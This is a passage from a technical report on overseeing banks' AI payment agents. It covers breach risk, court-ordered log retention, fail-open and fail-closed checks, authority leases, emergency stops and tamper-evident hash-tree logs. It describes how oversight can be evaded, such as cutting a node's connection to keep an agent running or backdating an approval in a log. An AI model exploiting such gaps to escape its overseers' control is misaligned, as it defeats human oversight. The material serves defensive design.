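In the last column of the next table, break-ins at different nodes are no longer independent. All 25 nodes run the same software, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that an intruder finds a flaw that opens them all. Each bank's total risk is still 3%.

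| | One central store | 25 independent stores | 25 stores with shared software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 100,000 records | 300,000 records | 300,000 records |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 1% | 53% | 47% |
| Loss per breach | 10 million records | 400,000 records | 400,000 records, or 10 million through the shared flaw |
| Chance of losing at least 2 million records in a year | 1% | 0.08% | 0.5% |

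Splitting the records among the banks means that one break-in exposes 4% of them instead of all, but it does not lower the expected loss. If every bank were as secure as the supervisor, the expected loss would still be 100,000 records a year. If each bank instead has a 3% chance of a breach each year, the expected loss is three times as high. At least one bank is then breached in about half of all years, compared with about one breach a century at the central store.

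Shared software removes part of the benefit of separate stores. If the stores were independent, there would be practically no chance of losing all ten million records in one year. The shared flaw raises that chance to 0.5%, half the central store's rate. The banks cannot easily avoid sharing software, because they have to apply the same rules and send comparable summaries, and common software is the cheapest way to do both. They could use two or three programs from different developers, but would then have to check that the programs all apply the rules the same way.

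The comparison also assumes that the central store replaces the local ones. A bank needs records to answer customers' complaints, so it may well keep its own raw log after sending the supervisor a copy. The expected losses then add up to 400,000 records a year, more than under either arrangement alone.

The figures also do not account for what an intruder hopes to gain. A store of ten million records justifies far more effort than one of 400,000, so larger stores may be breached more often. The larger store also lets an intruder link one person's payments at several banks, and a count of lost records does not measure this extra harm.

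### Wiretap records at the telephone companies

Records kept for oversight can attract spies. When a US court approves a wiretap, the telephone company helps carry it out and so holds information about whom the authorities are watching. On 13 November 2024, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that hackers affiliated with the People's Republic of China had broken into the networks of several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

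SC Media named AT&T, Lumen Technologies and Verizon among the companies and cited reports that the hackers had compromised requests for wiretap warrants. On 3 December, CISA (2024) and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on monitoring and securing such networks. SecurityWeek reported that, after months of investigation, it was still unknown how many victims there were or whether the hackers still had access. The court-order material had suggested an interest in US surveillance of suspected foreign agents, but officials came to think the hackers had a broader aim of getting deep into the telephone system.

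A foreign government that obtains a list of wiretap requests learns which people the authorities suspect. A supervisor's search history and its requests to banks would similarly reveal its suspicions, so they need as much protection as the raw logs.

The case does not clearly favour either architecture. The telephone companies each held their own records, as local nodes would, and one group of hackers still got into several of them. Treating the companies' risks as independent would therefore have underestimated the chance that several would be breached. But breaching a single national store of call records and wiretap requests would have given the hackers everything at once.

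### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court can make a company keep sensitive records that it had promised to delete. In a copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. The magistrate judge at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that keeping everything would conflict with users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and did not say whether it would preserve the deleted chats without an order. On 13 May, the judge ordered the company to keep and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

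According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The preservation order covered consumer accounts, the Team plan for small groups and most developers who connect to the models directly. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or customers with zero-retention contracts. District judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge to the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete their chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

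The two sides later agreed to end the ongoing duty. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, released OpenAI from keeping most new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to retain the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, wherever the users were.

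A second dispute concerned which logs the publishers could examine. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The parties ended up in court over a sample of 20 million, a small part of the tens of billions that OpenAI retains in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, by the publishers' own account, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample (200 to 1,200 conversations) might bear on their claim that ChatGPT recites articles word for word.

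The publishers also wanted their experts to study how ChatGPT drew on news content and how often it attributed false statements to a newspaper, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Measuring how often something happens requires counting the cases in which it doesn't, so most of the conversations in such a sample will look irrelevant. A supervisor has the same problem with agent logs, because recognising an unusual payment requires comparing it with many ordinary ones.

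Wang rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the sample itself and hand over the conversations it found. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI complied after masking personal details, and limited what the publishers could copy or print. In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reciting protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI called these demands an invasion of privacy, which is advocacy because it was a party to the case. However, the court's documents confirm how far the preservation order reached.

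Access controls would not have helped the users who had deleted their chats, because the court had overridden the deletion. Customers with zero-retention contracts were safe because there was nothing to preserve. The same applies to a payment agent's log. A court can suspend a plan by the banks to delete invoices after 90 days, but it cannot recover text that the node never stored.

One such order to a centralised supervisor could cover the customers of all 25 banks. Under federated oversight, a litigant would have to seek an order against each bank separately, which is slower and would usually expose fewer people. But a small bank might comply with the first order it receives, whereas OpenAI could afford to contest its orders for months.

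### Names in the US trading record

In 2012, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required stock exchanges to plan a Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database in which regulators could follow each order to buy or sell securities across brokers and exchanges. The plan the SEC approved in 2016 required brokers to report each customer's name, address, date of birth and social security number.

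The SEC has since stopped requiring most of these details. In 2020, it let brokers stop reporting social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. On 10 February 2025, the SEC's *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2025) extended the exemption to names, addresses and years of birth for people whom the database can identify by a code.

The code still lets a regulator connect a customer's trades at different brokers without knowing who the customer is, because the same person always receives the same code. A broker first converts the customer's social security number into another value and sends it separately from the other customer data. A separate part of the database then converts that value into the code, which the broker never learns. To find out the customer's name, the regulator asks a broker that reported one of the accounts.

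The protection depends on keeping the second conversion secret. A nine-digit number has at most a billion possible values, so anyone who could run both conversions could try every number and match the codes to people.

The SEC acknowledges that regulators will lose time, because staff now have to contact brokers for names they could previously look up. It decided that the benefit of having the names on file no longer justified the risk of a breach. A criminal who knew someone's name, address and recent trades, for example, could impersonate that person to a broker. As evidence that the threat has grown, the SEC cites the FBI's count of internet crime complaints, which rose from 351,937 in 2018 to 800,944 in 2022. This is weak support for the decision, because complaints about personal data breaches rose much less, from 50,642 to 58,859, and neither figure measures attacks on regulators' databases.

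SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's trade association, praised the decision and noted that it had voiced strong concerns for a decade. In January 2026, the SEC went further with its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), which covers the customer information system. The operator must also delete customer details that brokers had already reported, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the order, *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*. Another amendment, intended to cut costs, lets the exchanges delete all data older than three years, according to Markets Media's *SEC Cuts Cost of Consolidated Audit Trail*.

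This hybrid holds transactions centrally and leaves identities with the brokers. A similar arrangement for the 25 banks would let the supervisor see that one coded account had received money from customers of every bank, and then ask a bank who owned the account. As with any coded payment metadata, the supervisor might still recognise some people.

### Central security and its limits

A central operator has advantages in protecting records. It can pay for a specialist team to watch the store day and night, has only one system to repair when somebody finds a flaw, and can restrict access to a few trained people and audit what they open. A small bank may have one technician who looks after the node along with everything else. In the exposure example, the central store's expected loss is lower only because its security is better.

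Even before names were removed from the audit trail, its plan called for strong protections. Data would be encrypted when entering and leaving the database, and personal details would be stored separately from transactions. Personal details would also be masked for everyone except authorised users, who would need permission and an additional login step. OpenAI likewise says that it stores the chats covered by the court order separately, and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access them. These accounts describe intended controls, not how often an employee or intruder could get past them. The SEC says that the most secure way to deal with sensitive customer data is to "eliminate its collection altogether".

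An access log shows which employee opened which record. It deters snooping only if someone reviews it and can recognise an improper search. An analyst who opens 200 customers' records a day for legitimate reasons can also open a neighbour's without standing out. If the analyst has to enter a case number for each search, a reviewer can at least check whether the neighbour is connected to the case. The log also needs to be stored where the analyst cannot edit it.

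Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before anyone can open a record. This stops someone acting alone, but not two people who collude or a manager who tells both to comply. A reviewer who faces hundreds of requests a day may also be unable to check each one properly. The method does not suit searches across all the banks, which are the main reason for having a central store, because the software has to read millions of records, too many for a second employee to approve one by one.

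Encrypting stored records protects them if someone steals the disks. But the supervisor's software has to decrypt the records to search them, so an employee with a valid account can read them, as can an intruder with that employee's password. The banks could hold the decryption keys instead, but the supervisor would then need their cooperation for every search, much as it would under federated oversight.

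A hardware enclave can keep records hidden even while software is using them. It is a protected area of a processor that runs a program out of reach of the rest of the machine, including the administrator's tools. It can also produce a signed statement identifying the program. Each bank could check this statement and then send an encrypted list of the day's payees to an enclave at the supervisor. The program would report only the new accounts that appeared on ten or more lists, and the supervisor's staff would never see the lists. The banks would still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer had made no serious mistakes. They would also need to inspect every new version of the program, since a small change could make it release the full lists.

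Access logs, second approvals, encryption and enclaves restrain employees and intruders more than they restrain the supervisor, who usually decides which searches to authorise. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest limiting both the detail and the number of records that each party can obtain. One party might receive only totals, another might receive records with the names removed, and a third might receive identifiable records. Some parties might be able to search everything, while others could run only approved queries or would need a compelling reason to request particular records. An agency might have to convince an independent adjudicator before investigating a named user. In the banking example, the adjudicator could be a judge who has no part in supervising the banks.

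Some regulators routinely need names. Chan and colleagues cite the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects personal information about traders above a certain size so that it can combine their accounts at different brokers. A similar threshold for the banks would reveal the names of their largest customers but not those of most shop owners.

Legal limits on access can also change after the records exist. If a new government allowed the police to search payment agents' logs for any purpose, the police could get years of records from a central store on the same day. With local stores, the government would first have to obtain them from 25 banks, which would give the banks and their customers time to object. This delay is one of the stronger arguments for federated oversight, though the argument would hardly apply if the law also required every bank to install a search connection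 for the police.

### The employer as the local node

Federated oversight does not protect a bank's employees from the bank. Suppose a clerk uses an agent to answer customers' letters. The raw log contains each request, the time, the drafts and the clerk's corrections, along with any questions the clerk asked the agent about sick leave or a union meeting. The bank could use the log to work out how fast the clerk works and which letters cause trouble. It could study all of this and still send the external supervisor a summary report with nothing unusual in it.

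Chan and colleagues note that employers already monitor their staff through supervision and performance reviews. Agent logs could make this monitoring much more detailed at little extra cost, because the bank already has to record the agents' actions for other reasons. The GDPR's bar on using personal data for purposes incompatible with those it was collected for applies to these logs.

Whether workers have any control over such records depends partly on the product. On OpenAI's Team plan, each user decides whether to retain conversations, while on the Enterprise and Edu plans the customer's administrators set how long they are kept. The preservation order did not cover employees' chats on the Enterprise plan, but their employer still controlled retention.

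A central authority could reduce this kind of surveillance. The shared rules might forbid banks from using agent logs in performance reviews and require the node to notify employees when a manager opens their records. Under centralised oversight, the supervisor could go further by keeping the logs itself and refusing the bank access to the parts about its staff. The staff would then have to trust the supervisor instead of their employer, but the supervisor has less interest in how fast they work.

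The local administrator is harder to control. Withanage and colleagues assume that local agencies normally follow the rules but remain exposed to dishonest insiders, stolen passwords and coercion. At a small bank, the administrator may know many of the people in the log and may also maintain the record of who has opened it. A central analyst in another city would have fewer personal reasons to look. The bank can reduce the risk by sending that record to a different department, or to another organisation if it has no suitable department.

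The usual summary report would not reveal snooping, because reading a record does not change what the agent did. The node would still report 41 held orders. The shared rules could require each node to count how often people open raw records, by job and reason. If managers at one bank opened their staff's logs 900 times in a month and no other bank reported more than 20, the supervisor would know where to send an inspector without learning whose logs were opened. The count would miss an administrator who copied the files directly from the disk.

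Chan and colleagues also mention arrangements in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. At the bank, staff representatives could hold a second key to the logs of employees' agents, so that a manager could not open them alone. In an urgent fraud investigation, the manager could not always wait for a representative, so the bank would need an emergency procedure for opening logs without one and telling the representatives afterwards which logs the manager opened and why.

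## Outages, delays and out-of-date rules

Suppose the payment agent is about to pay the packaging supplier, but the software that should check the payment does not respond. The system's designers need to decide in advance what happens next. A system fails open if it lets actions proceed when it cannot make the check, and fails closed if it blocks them. Failing open keeps the shop's business running without protection, so an attacker who can cause an outage can also switch off the rules. Failing closed keeps the protection, but a single fault can stop every agent that depends on the check.

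### Why the choice depends on the action

The €3,400 payment to a new supplier should wait. A delay of a few hours costs the shop little, while money sent to a forger may never come back. But suppose the agent finds that a payment scheduled for tonight is going to a forger's account and tries to cancel it. If the system fails closed, it blocks the cancellation and the money leaves. The rules therefore need a separate answer for each kind of action:

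| Action | If nobody can check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order book | Proceed | Nothing changes outside the shop |
| Pay €90 to a regular supplier | Proceed, up to a daily total | An error would cost little |
| Pay €3,400 to a new supplier | Hold | The payment is hard to reverse |
| Cancel a payment that looks fraudulent | Proceed | Waiting lets the money leave |
| Add a person who may approve payments | Block | A mistake would weaken every later check |

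If a central gateway holds the only keys to the payment network, its outage stops every payment. To let some payments through, the banks would need their own keys, which an agent could also use to bypass the gateway when it is working. A local node has more options when it loses contact with the supervisor, because it still has the bank's key, the bank's records and the last rules it received.

In their proposed Agent Operating System, Sharma and Shah insist that local software must not bypass control because the centre is unreachable. They suggest planning reduced modes of operation, in which a customer-support agent might give limited answers and a safety-critical controller might halt. The system should record which mode it was in, so that nobody later mistakes reduced operation for normal operation. They also treat a missing human approver as a failure that needs a plan. If the shop owner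 is asleep when the agent asks for approval, the rules could name a second approver or cancel the request after a fixed time.

If the gateway crashes after forwarding a payment order but before replying, the agent cannot tell whether the supplier has received the money. Trying again could pay the supplier twice, for €6,800 in total. Sharma and Shah point out that software can safely repeat a read, but a payment needs protection against duplicates. The usual solution is to give each order a unique number, so the payment network can reject a second order with the same number.

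### Availability in figures

Suppose the supervisor's gateway works 99.9% of the time, and each bank's node, with a smaller team behind it, works 99.5% of the time. These figures are invented. A year has 8,760 hours, so the gateway is down for 8.8 hours a year and each node for 44 hours. If the nodes fail independently, the chance that all 25 are working at a given moment is

0.995²⁵ ≈ 88%

| Hours per year | One gateway | 25 independent nodes |
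|---|---|---|
| A given bank's agents are stopped | 8.8 | 44 |
| At least one bank's agents are stopped | 8.8 | 1,032 |
| At least three banks' agents are stopped | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| All 25 banks' agents are stopped | 8.8 | Practically 0 |

Each bank loses five times as many hours with its own node as with the gateway, but the nodes rarely fail at the same time. A shop owner would prefer the gateway, but a supervisor worried about the whole country's payments stopping at once might accept more frequent local failures.

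A hybrid can be worse than either for an individual bank. If every payment needs both the node and the supervisor's approval, both have to be working:

0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 99.4%

The bank's agents would then be stopped for about 52 hours a year. The node can avoid the extra hours only if it can decide without the supervisor.

The supervisor could also run a second gateway. Two independent gateways, each available 99.9% of the time, would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year. Sharma and Shah warn that such redundancy helps only if the failures are sufficiently independent, and those of two services in the same region with the same data source may not be. The 25 nodes' failures may not be independent either. If faults in shared software or rules caused a fifth of each node's downtime, all 25 banks would stop together for 8.8 hours a year, as long as with the single gateway, and each would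 stop for another 35 hours on its own.

### Leases and the delay in withdrawing authority

A lease lets a node use cached rules or permissions for a fixed time before it must renew them. The node can keep working through a short outage, but until the lease expires it may also keep using a permission that the supervisor has withdrawn. If a lease lasts 15 minutes and an agent takes 40 actions a minute, the agent can take up to 600 more actions after the supervisor withdraws its permission.

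| Length of lease | Most actions after withdrawal | Renewals per day for 25 nodes | Longest outage a node can work through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40 | 36,000 | 1 minute |
| 15 minutes | 600 | 2,400 | 15 minutes |
| 24 hours | 57,600 | 25 | 24 hours |

A shorter lease limits the damage but makes the node depend more on the centre. The node can reduce this trade-off by renewing early. If it renews a 15-minute lease every minute, a withdrawal normally takes effect within a minute, or 40 actions. The agent could then take the full 600 actions only if the node had lost contact with the supervisor. Someone who controls the bank's network could still cut that connection on purpose to keep an agent running for the rest of its lease.

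The number of actions is also a poor measure of the possible loss. If 60 of the 600 actions were payments to new payees just under the €2,000 threshold, the agent could send out almost €120,000. A lease can therefore carry a spending limit as well as an expiry time. Sharma and Shah attach both to each grant of authority. In their example, an agent that summarises an incident gets five minutes and a budget of $1.50. When one agent passes work to several others at once, their combined budgets must not exceed what remains of the first agent's.

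Sharma and Shah would let a local system make low-risk decisions from cached rules but require it to ask a regional or global authority about high-impact, ambiguous or cross-domain actions. The deployment's specification has to list the decisions that must wait for an answer. In the banking example, the list might include payments above €50,000 and invoices in a currency the rules do not mention. Small payments to regular suppliers could continue under a lease.

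Different kinds of information can also go out of date at different rates. A slightly old record of how quickly a service responds does little harm, but an old record of who may spend money can do a lot. For high-risk actions, Sharma and Shah recommend granting authority for short periods and using a live check to confirm that it still holds. They leave open how organisations with separate systems can keep withdrawals of authority consistent.

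### A purchase under an old spending limit

Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of out-of-date authority. A company uses an agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. The negotiation with one seller's agent takes several days. Partway through, the person responsible realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access-management system. The buying agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit.

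The company's central system held the correct limit throughout, but storing it centrally was not enough to prevent the mistake. The agent needed to check the limit again before committing the money. A 15-minute lease would also have worked, because it would have expired hundreds of times during the negotiation.

Once the deal has closed, the company cannot reverse it alone, since the seller may already have allocated stock or hired subcontractors. Its practical option is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent ask for confirmation before the final commitment and that the marketplace provide a cooling-off period during which a person can still intervene. The banks could similarly hold each first payment to a new supplier for two hours after approval, so that a withdrawal arriving in that time would still stop the payment.

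### Outages at Google Cloud and Cloudflare

On 12 June 2025, a policy check brought down much of Google Cloud. The check, called Service Control, runs separately in each region but reads quotas and policies from data that Google copies worldwide almost instantly, according to the copy of Google's incident report posted by its customer Ventrata. Google had added a feature to the check on 29 May and released the code region by region. The faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, so the gradual release never tested it. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds and made the check crash repeatedly, as quoted by Willison (2025).

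Cyber Security News reported that the outage affected more than 60 products, including Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models. Google bypassed the faulty check, and most regions recovered within two hours. One large region took much longer because its policy database became overloaded, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) gives the total duration as 7 hours and 27 minutes. According to BTW Media, infrastructure that customers were already running was not directly affected, so the failure mainly affected new requests, which would have been a serious problem for an agent that makes one at every step.

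Google afterwards promised to make Service Control fail open, so that it serves requests even when an individual check fails. This is reasonable for a quota check, because a customer who briefly exceeds a quota usually does limited harm, but it would be a poor precedent for the new-payee rule.

Five months later, a similar fault at Cloudflare, a company that passes traffic between websites and their visitors, interrupted ChatGPT, the video service Sora and reportedly Claude. About 20% of the world's websites use Cloudflare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions that caused a query to return duplicate entries. The duplicates made a configuration file too large for the software that read it, and Cloudflare sent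 that file to every machine in its network. Failures began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working normally by 17:06.

The file belonged to a system that scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software. The newer one returned errors, so visitors could not reach the websites. The older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. A check can also fail by producing wrong results, which neither a fail-open nor a fail-closed setting will catch, because the software does not register a fault.

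The team also took time to find the cause, and at first suspected an attack. The system generated a new file every five minutes, and some files were good and others bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. After the engineers restored the file, a backlog of login attempts slowed the customer dashboard for most of another hour. The banks' gateway would need to release held payments gradually to avoid a similar slowdown.

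Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, according to ThousandEyes. On 20 August 2026, a failure at Google confined to one region, us-west1 in Oregon, degraded services for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). The affected services included identity and access management, which determines who may do what. A node with a 15-minute lease that depended on that region for renewals could have lost its authority long before the service recovered. A 24-hour lease would have covered the outage, but with a much longer delay in withdrawing authority.

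### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and blocks suspicious activity there. The company distributes the detection rules centrally, so the arrangement resembles 25 nodes that enforce the supervisor's rules locally. On 19 July 2024, one rule update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total by Microsoft's estimate. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

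According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of rule defined 21 input fields, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value in the last field, so the software never had to read it. When one of the new rules required a particular value there, the software tried to read a twenty-first value that did not exist, and the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic validator was also written for 21 fields, so it had approved the rule.

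CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that computers that did not connect during that period were unaffected, as were those running Mac or Linux. Withdrawing the update did not repair the machines that had already crashed. About 97% of the Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). In the banking example, a faulty rule could likewise disable the nodes in an hour and leave each bank's technician with days of repairs.

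CrowdStrike already released its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to the rules, which the company treated as configuration data and sent to everyone at once. Google and Cloudflare also distributed a small piece of data everywhere without a staged release. The availability table above therefore makes the 25 nodes look more reliable than they are, because it assumes independent failures, but the nodes all receive the same rules. These three cases cannot establish which architecture fails more often, because a single bank's node can break without making the news.

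### Staged roll-out

After the failure, CrowdStrike began to release rule updates in stages too. An update first goes to a small test group, called a canary, and then to larger and larger groups. At each stage, the company collects data on the update's effects before continuing, and it can withdraw the update if there is a problem. The supervisor could do the same, sending a new rule to one bank, then to four more an hour later and to the remaining 20 an hour after that. If the rule crashed the first node, the agents at the other 24 banks would keep working.

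The cost is slower protection. Cloudflare updates its bot-detection file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, and CrowdStrike designed its rule updates for speed for a similar reason. In the forged-invoice campaign, each bank's agents make ten fraudulent payments a day. If the supervisor had a rule that stopped them, four banks would wait one hour for it and 20 would wait two. Assuming the payments were spread evenly over the day, the delay would let through

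(4 × 1 + 20 × 2) × 10/24 ≈ 18 payments

It may be reasonable to accept eighteen forged payments to avoid a simultaneous failure at all 25 banks. In a faster attack, the supervisor might shorten the wait to minutes.

A staged release finds only the faults that the early stages trigger. Google's code reached every region without failing because no policy change had triggered the faulty part. The first bank should therefore receive some test payments that the new rule should allow, some that it should hold and some that it should block. Banks also apply different versions of the rules during the roll-out, so each summary report needs to state which version was in use. Otherwise, the supervisor could mistake a change in the rules for a change in the agents' behaviour.

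Withdrawals of authority should skip the staged release, because an agent that is sending money to a criminal has to stop at once. But a malformed withdrawal could stop every agent in the country. Nodes could immediately accept a withdrawal that covers a few agents, but require a second signature from the supervisor for one that covers more than, say, a tenth of a bank's agents.

### Local override

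CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they install rule updates. A bank with the same control could delay a suspicious update or return to the last version that worked, but it could also avoid a rule it disliked. A safer override would limit the bank to restoring a recently approved version or choosing stricter settings, and would expire after a few hours unless the supervisor extended it.

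During the Cloudflare outage, the company's engineers reduced the damage by routing two services around the failing software. Customers also improvised workarounds, and Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for them to ask afterwards, such as who approved emergency routing changes, whether staff moved work to unapproved services and whether anyone has a plan to undo the workarounds. If a bank forgot to undo a workaround, payments could continue to bypass the node. The node should therefore record every override and report to the supervisor when it started, when it ended and who approved it.

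### A tested emergency stop

An emergency stop can switch off either the check or the agents, and operators need to know which. Google had built a "red button" for the faulty policy check before the outage. According to BTW Media, its engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 and finished rolling it out after about 40. Cloudflare is adding more such switches for its own features. Switching off a faulty new-payee check would let payments resume, but without that protection. If the agents are misbehaving, the supervisor needs to stop them and leave the checks running.

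*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes automatic triggers for stopping hospital agents and ties an agent's retirement to the withdrawal of its credentials. A stopped agent without credentials cannot act even if another program restarts it. The evidence comes from a simulation with assumed probabilities, so it does not show how quickly a real stop would work. In the simulation, the extra work of central control grew non-linearly with the number of agents.

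The stop must not depend on the system that has failed. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that was down. The banks therefore need a separate way to reach their nodes. Leases provide a backup that requires no message. If the supervisor stops renewing them, every agent loses its authority within 15 minutes, even at a bank the supervisor cannot contact.

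A test should measure how long the stop takes and what it leaves unfinished. The supervisor could stop one bank's agents on a quiet Sunday, note the time of the last action and check whether any agent had a second route to the payment network. An agent might have paid six of ten suppliers when the stop arrives. Sharma and Shah require the system to define what happens to half-finished work like this. The node should compare its record with the payment network's before it lets the agent continue, so that the agent does not pay the first six suppliers twice.

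## How to prove that local records are complete and unaltered

Under federated oversight, each bank writes the records that the supervisor will use to judge it. A bank can change, delete or omit entries, and may have a reason to. Suppose the payment agent sent the €3,400 before the shop owner approved it, and the packaging supplier turns out to be a forger. If the log shows no approval before the payment, the bank may have to refund the shop. A technician with access to the log could add an approval dated one minute before the payment. The day's summary report would still look normal, because the node computes it from the same log.

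Cryptography can make later changes to a record detectable with very little overhead, but it cannot show that the record was true when the node wrote it or that the node recorded everything. To check accuracy and completeness, the supervisor needs evidence from outside the bank.

### Fingerprints, chains and trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint. If the bank sends the supervisor a record's fingerprint today (a "commitment"), it cannot swap the record tomorrow without causing a mismatch.

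A fingerprint hides a record only if nobody can guess the record's contents. Someone who suspected that the shop had paid €3,400 to a particular supplier could compute the fingerprint of that record and check whether it matched. The node should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and store the number with the record.

In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the previous entry, so the last fingerprint depends on the whole log. Kodathala's gateway keeps such a chain and numbers every row in sequence. A checking routine recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first missing number, broken link or altered row. But anyone who can rewrite the whole table can also recompute every fingerprint, and the forged chain will pass this check. The gateway therefore lets operators copy the latest fingerprint to outside storage that nobody can overwrite.

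Signed entries still need an outside copy. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite their signed ledger and sign it again. Only someone who held an earlier export would notice.

A chain is also a clumsy way to prove that it contains one particular record. For the first of a million entries, the bank would have to supply a fingerprint for each later entry, about 32 megabytes in all. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, makes the proof much shorter:

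1. The node computes the fingerprint of each record.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, is left.
4. It sends the root to the supervisor, who stores it with the time of arrival.
5. When the supervisor later asks for a record, the node supplies it together with the neighbouring fingerprint at each level of the tree. The supervisor recomputes the path to the top and compares the result with the stored root.

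With eight records, the proof for record 6 consists of three fingerprints: that of record 5, the joint one for records 7 and 8, and the joint one for records 1 to 4. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more fingerprint. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of one million records needs a proof of 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A bank whose agents take 40,000 actions a day would log one million records in 25 days.

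The standard work on using trees for logs is Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They assume that the party keeping the log is untrustworthy and that auditors keep it honest by challenging it. That party must be able to prove that a given event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. The second proof lets the supervisor confirm that Tuesday's root covers everything Monday's did.

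Tamper-evident logging is fast enough for this purpose. Crosby and Wallach measured more than 1,750 events a second. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 records a second for its own software, using less than 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records. At that rate, one computer could process a day's records from all 25 banks in about eight seconds.

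The timing of the commitment matters more. A tree protects only events logged before the record-keeper turns dishonest, and nobody knows when that will happen. If the node sends its root at midnight, the technician has until midnight to add the false approval. Hourly roots would shorten this to an hour at most. Sealing each entry before the agent acts is safest, but Oswal and Cadeddu point out that requests then have to queue. Replying first and signing shortly afterwards is faster, but leaves time for someone to change the entry.

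Commitments must also remain verifiable after old data is deleted. Kodathala's rows are linked only through fingerprints of their contents, so the gateway can erase the contents when the retention period ends and the chain still verifies. The gateway records the erasure as a new entry. With this method, the bank could delete invoices after 90 days and still prove what the node decided about each payment.

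### Certificate Transparency

The largest system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, protects websites. A browser recognises a bank's website by a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. If an authority issues a false certificate by mistake or under pressure, an attacker can pose as the bank. Certificate Transparency therefore uses public logs, built as hash trees, to record the certificates authorities issue. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, and major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same idea to agents' actions on a computer, the system now protects billions of certificates.

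Although the banks cannot publish their agents' records, they can publish the roots. If all 25 roots appear in one public list every hour, everyone checks against the same roots, and a bank cannot give the supervisor one version of the log and an outside auditor another, each with its own root.

Shop owners could take the role of the site owners, since they know better than any auditor whether an approval is genuine. The bank would give each shop owner the record of every payment with its 640-byte proof. Few people would look at the records unprompted, so the shop owner's app would have to check each proof and compare the recorded approvals with those it had sent.

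Like the browsers, the payment network could refuse any agent's payment order that lacks a receipt for its log entry. An unrecorded payment would then fail, so the bank would have a reason to record every payment.

### Committing to more than the bank discloses

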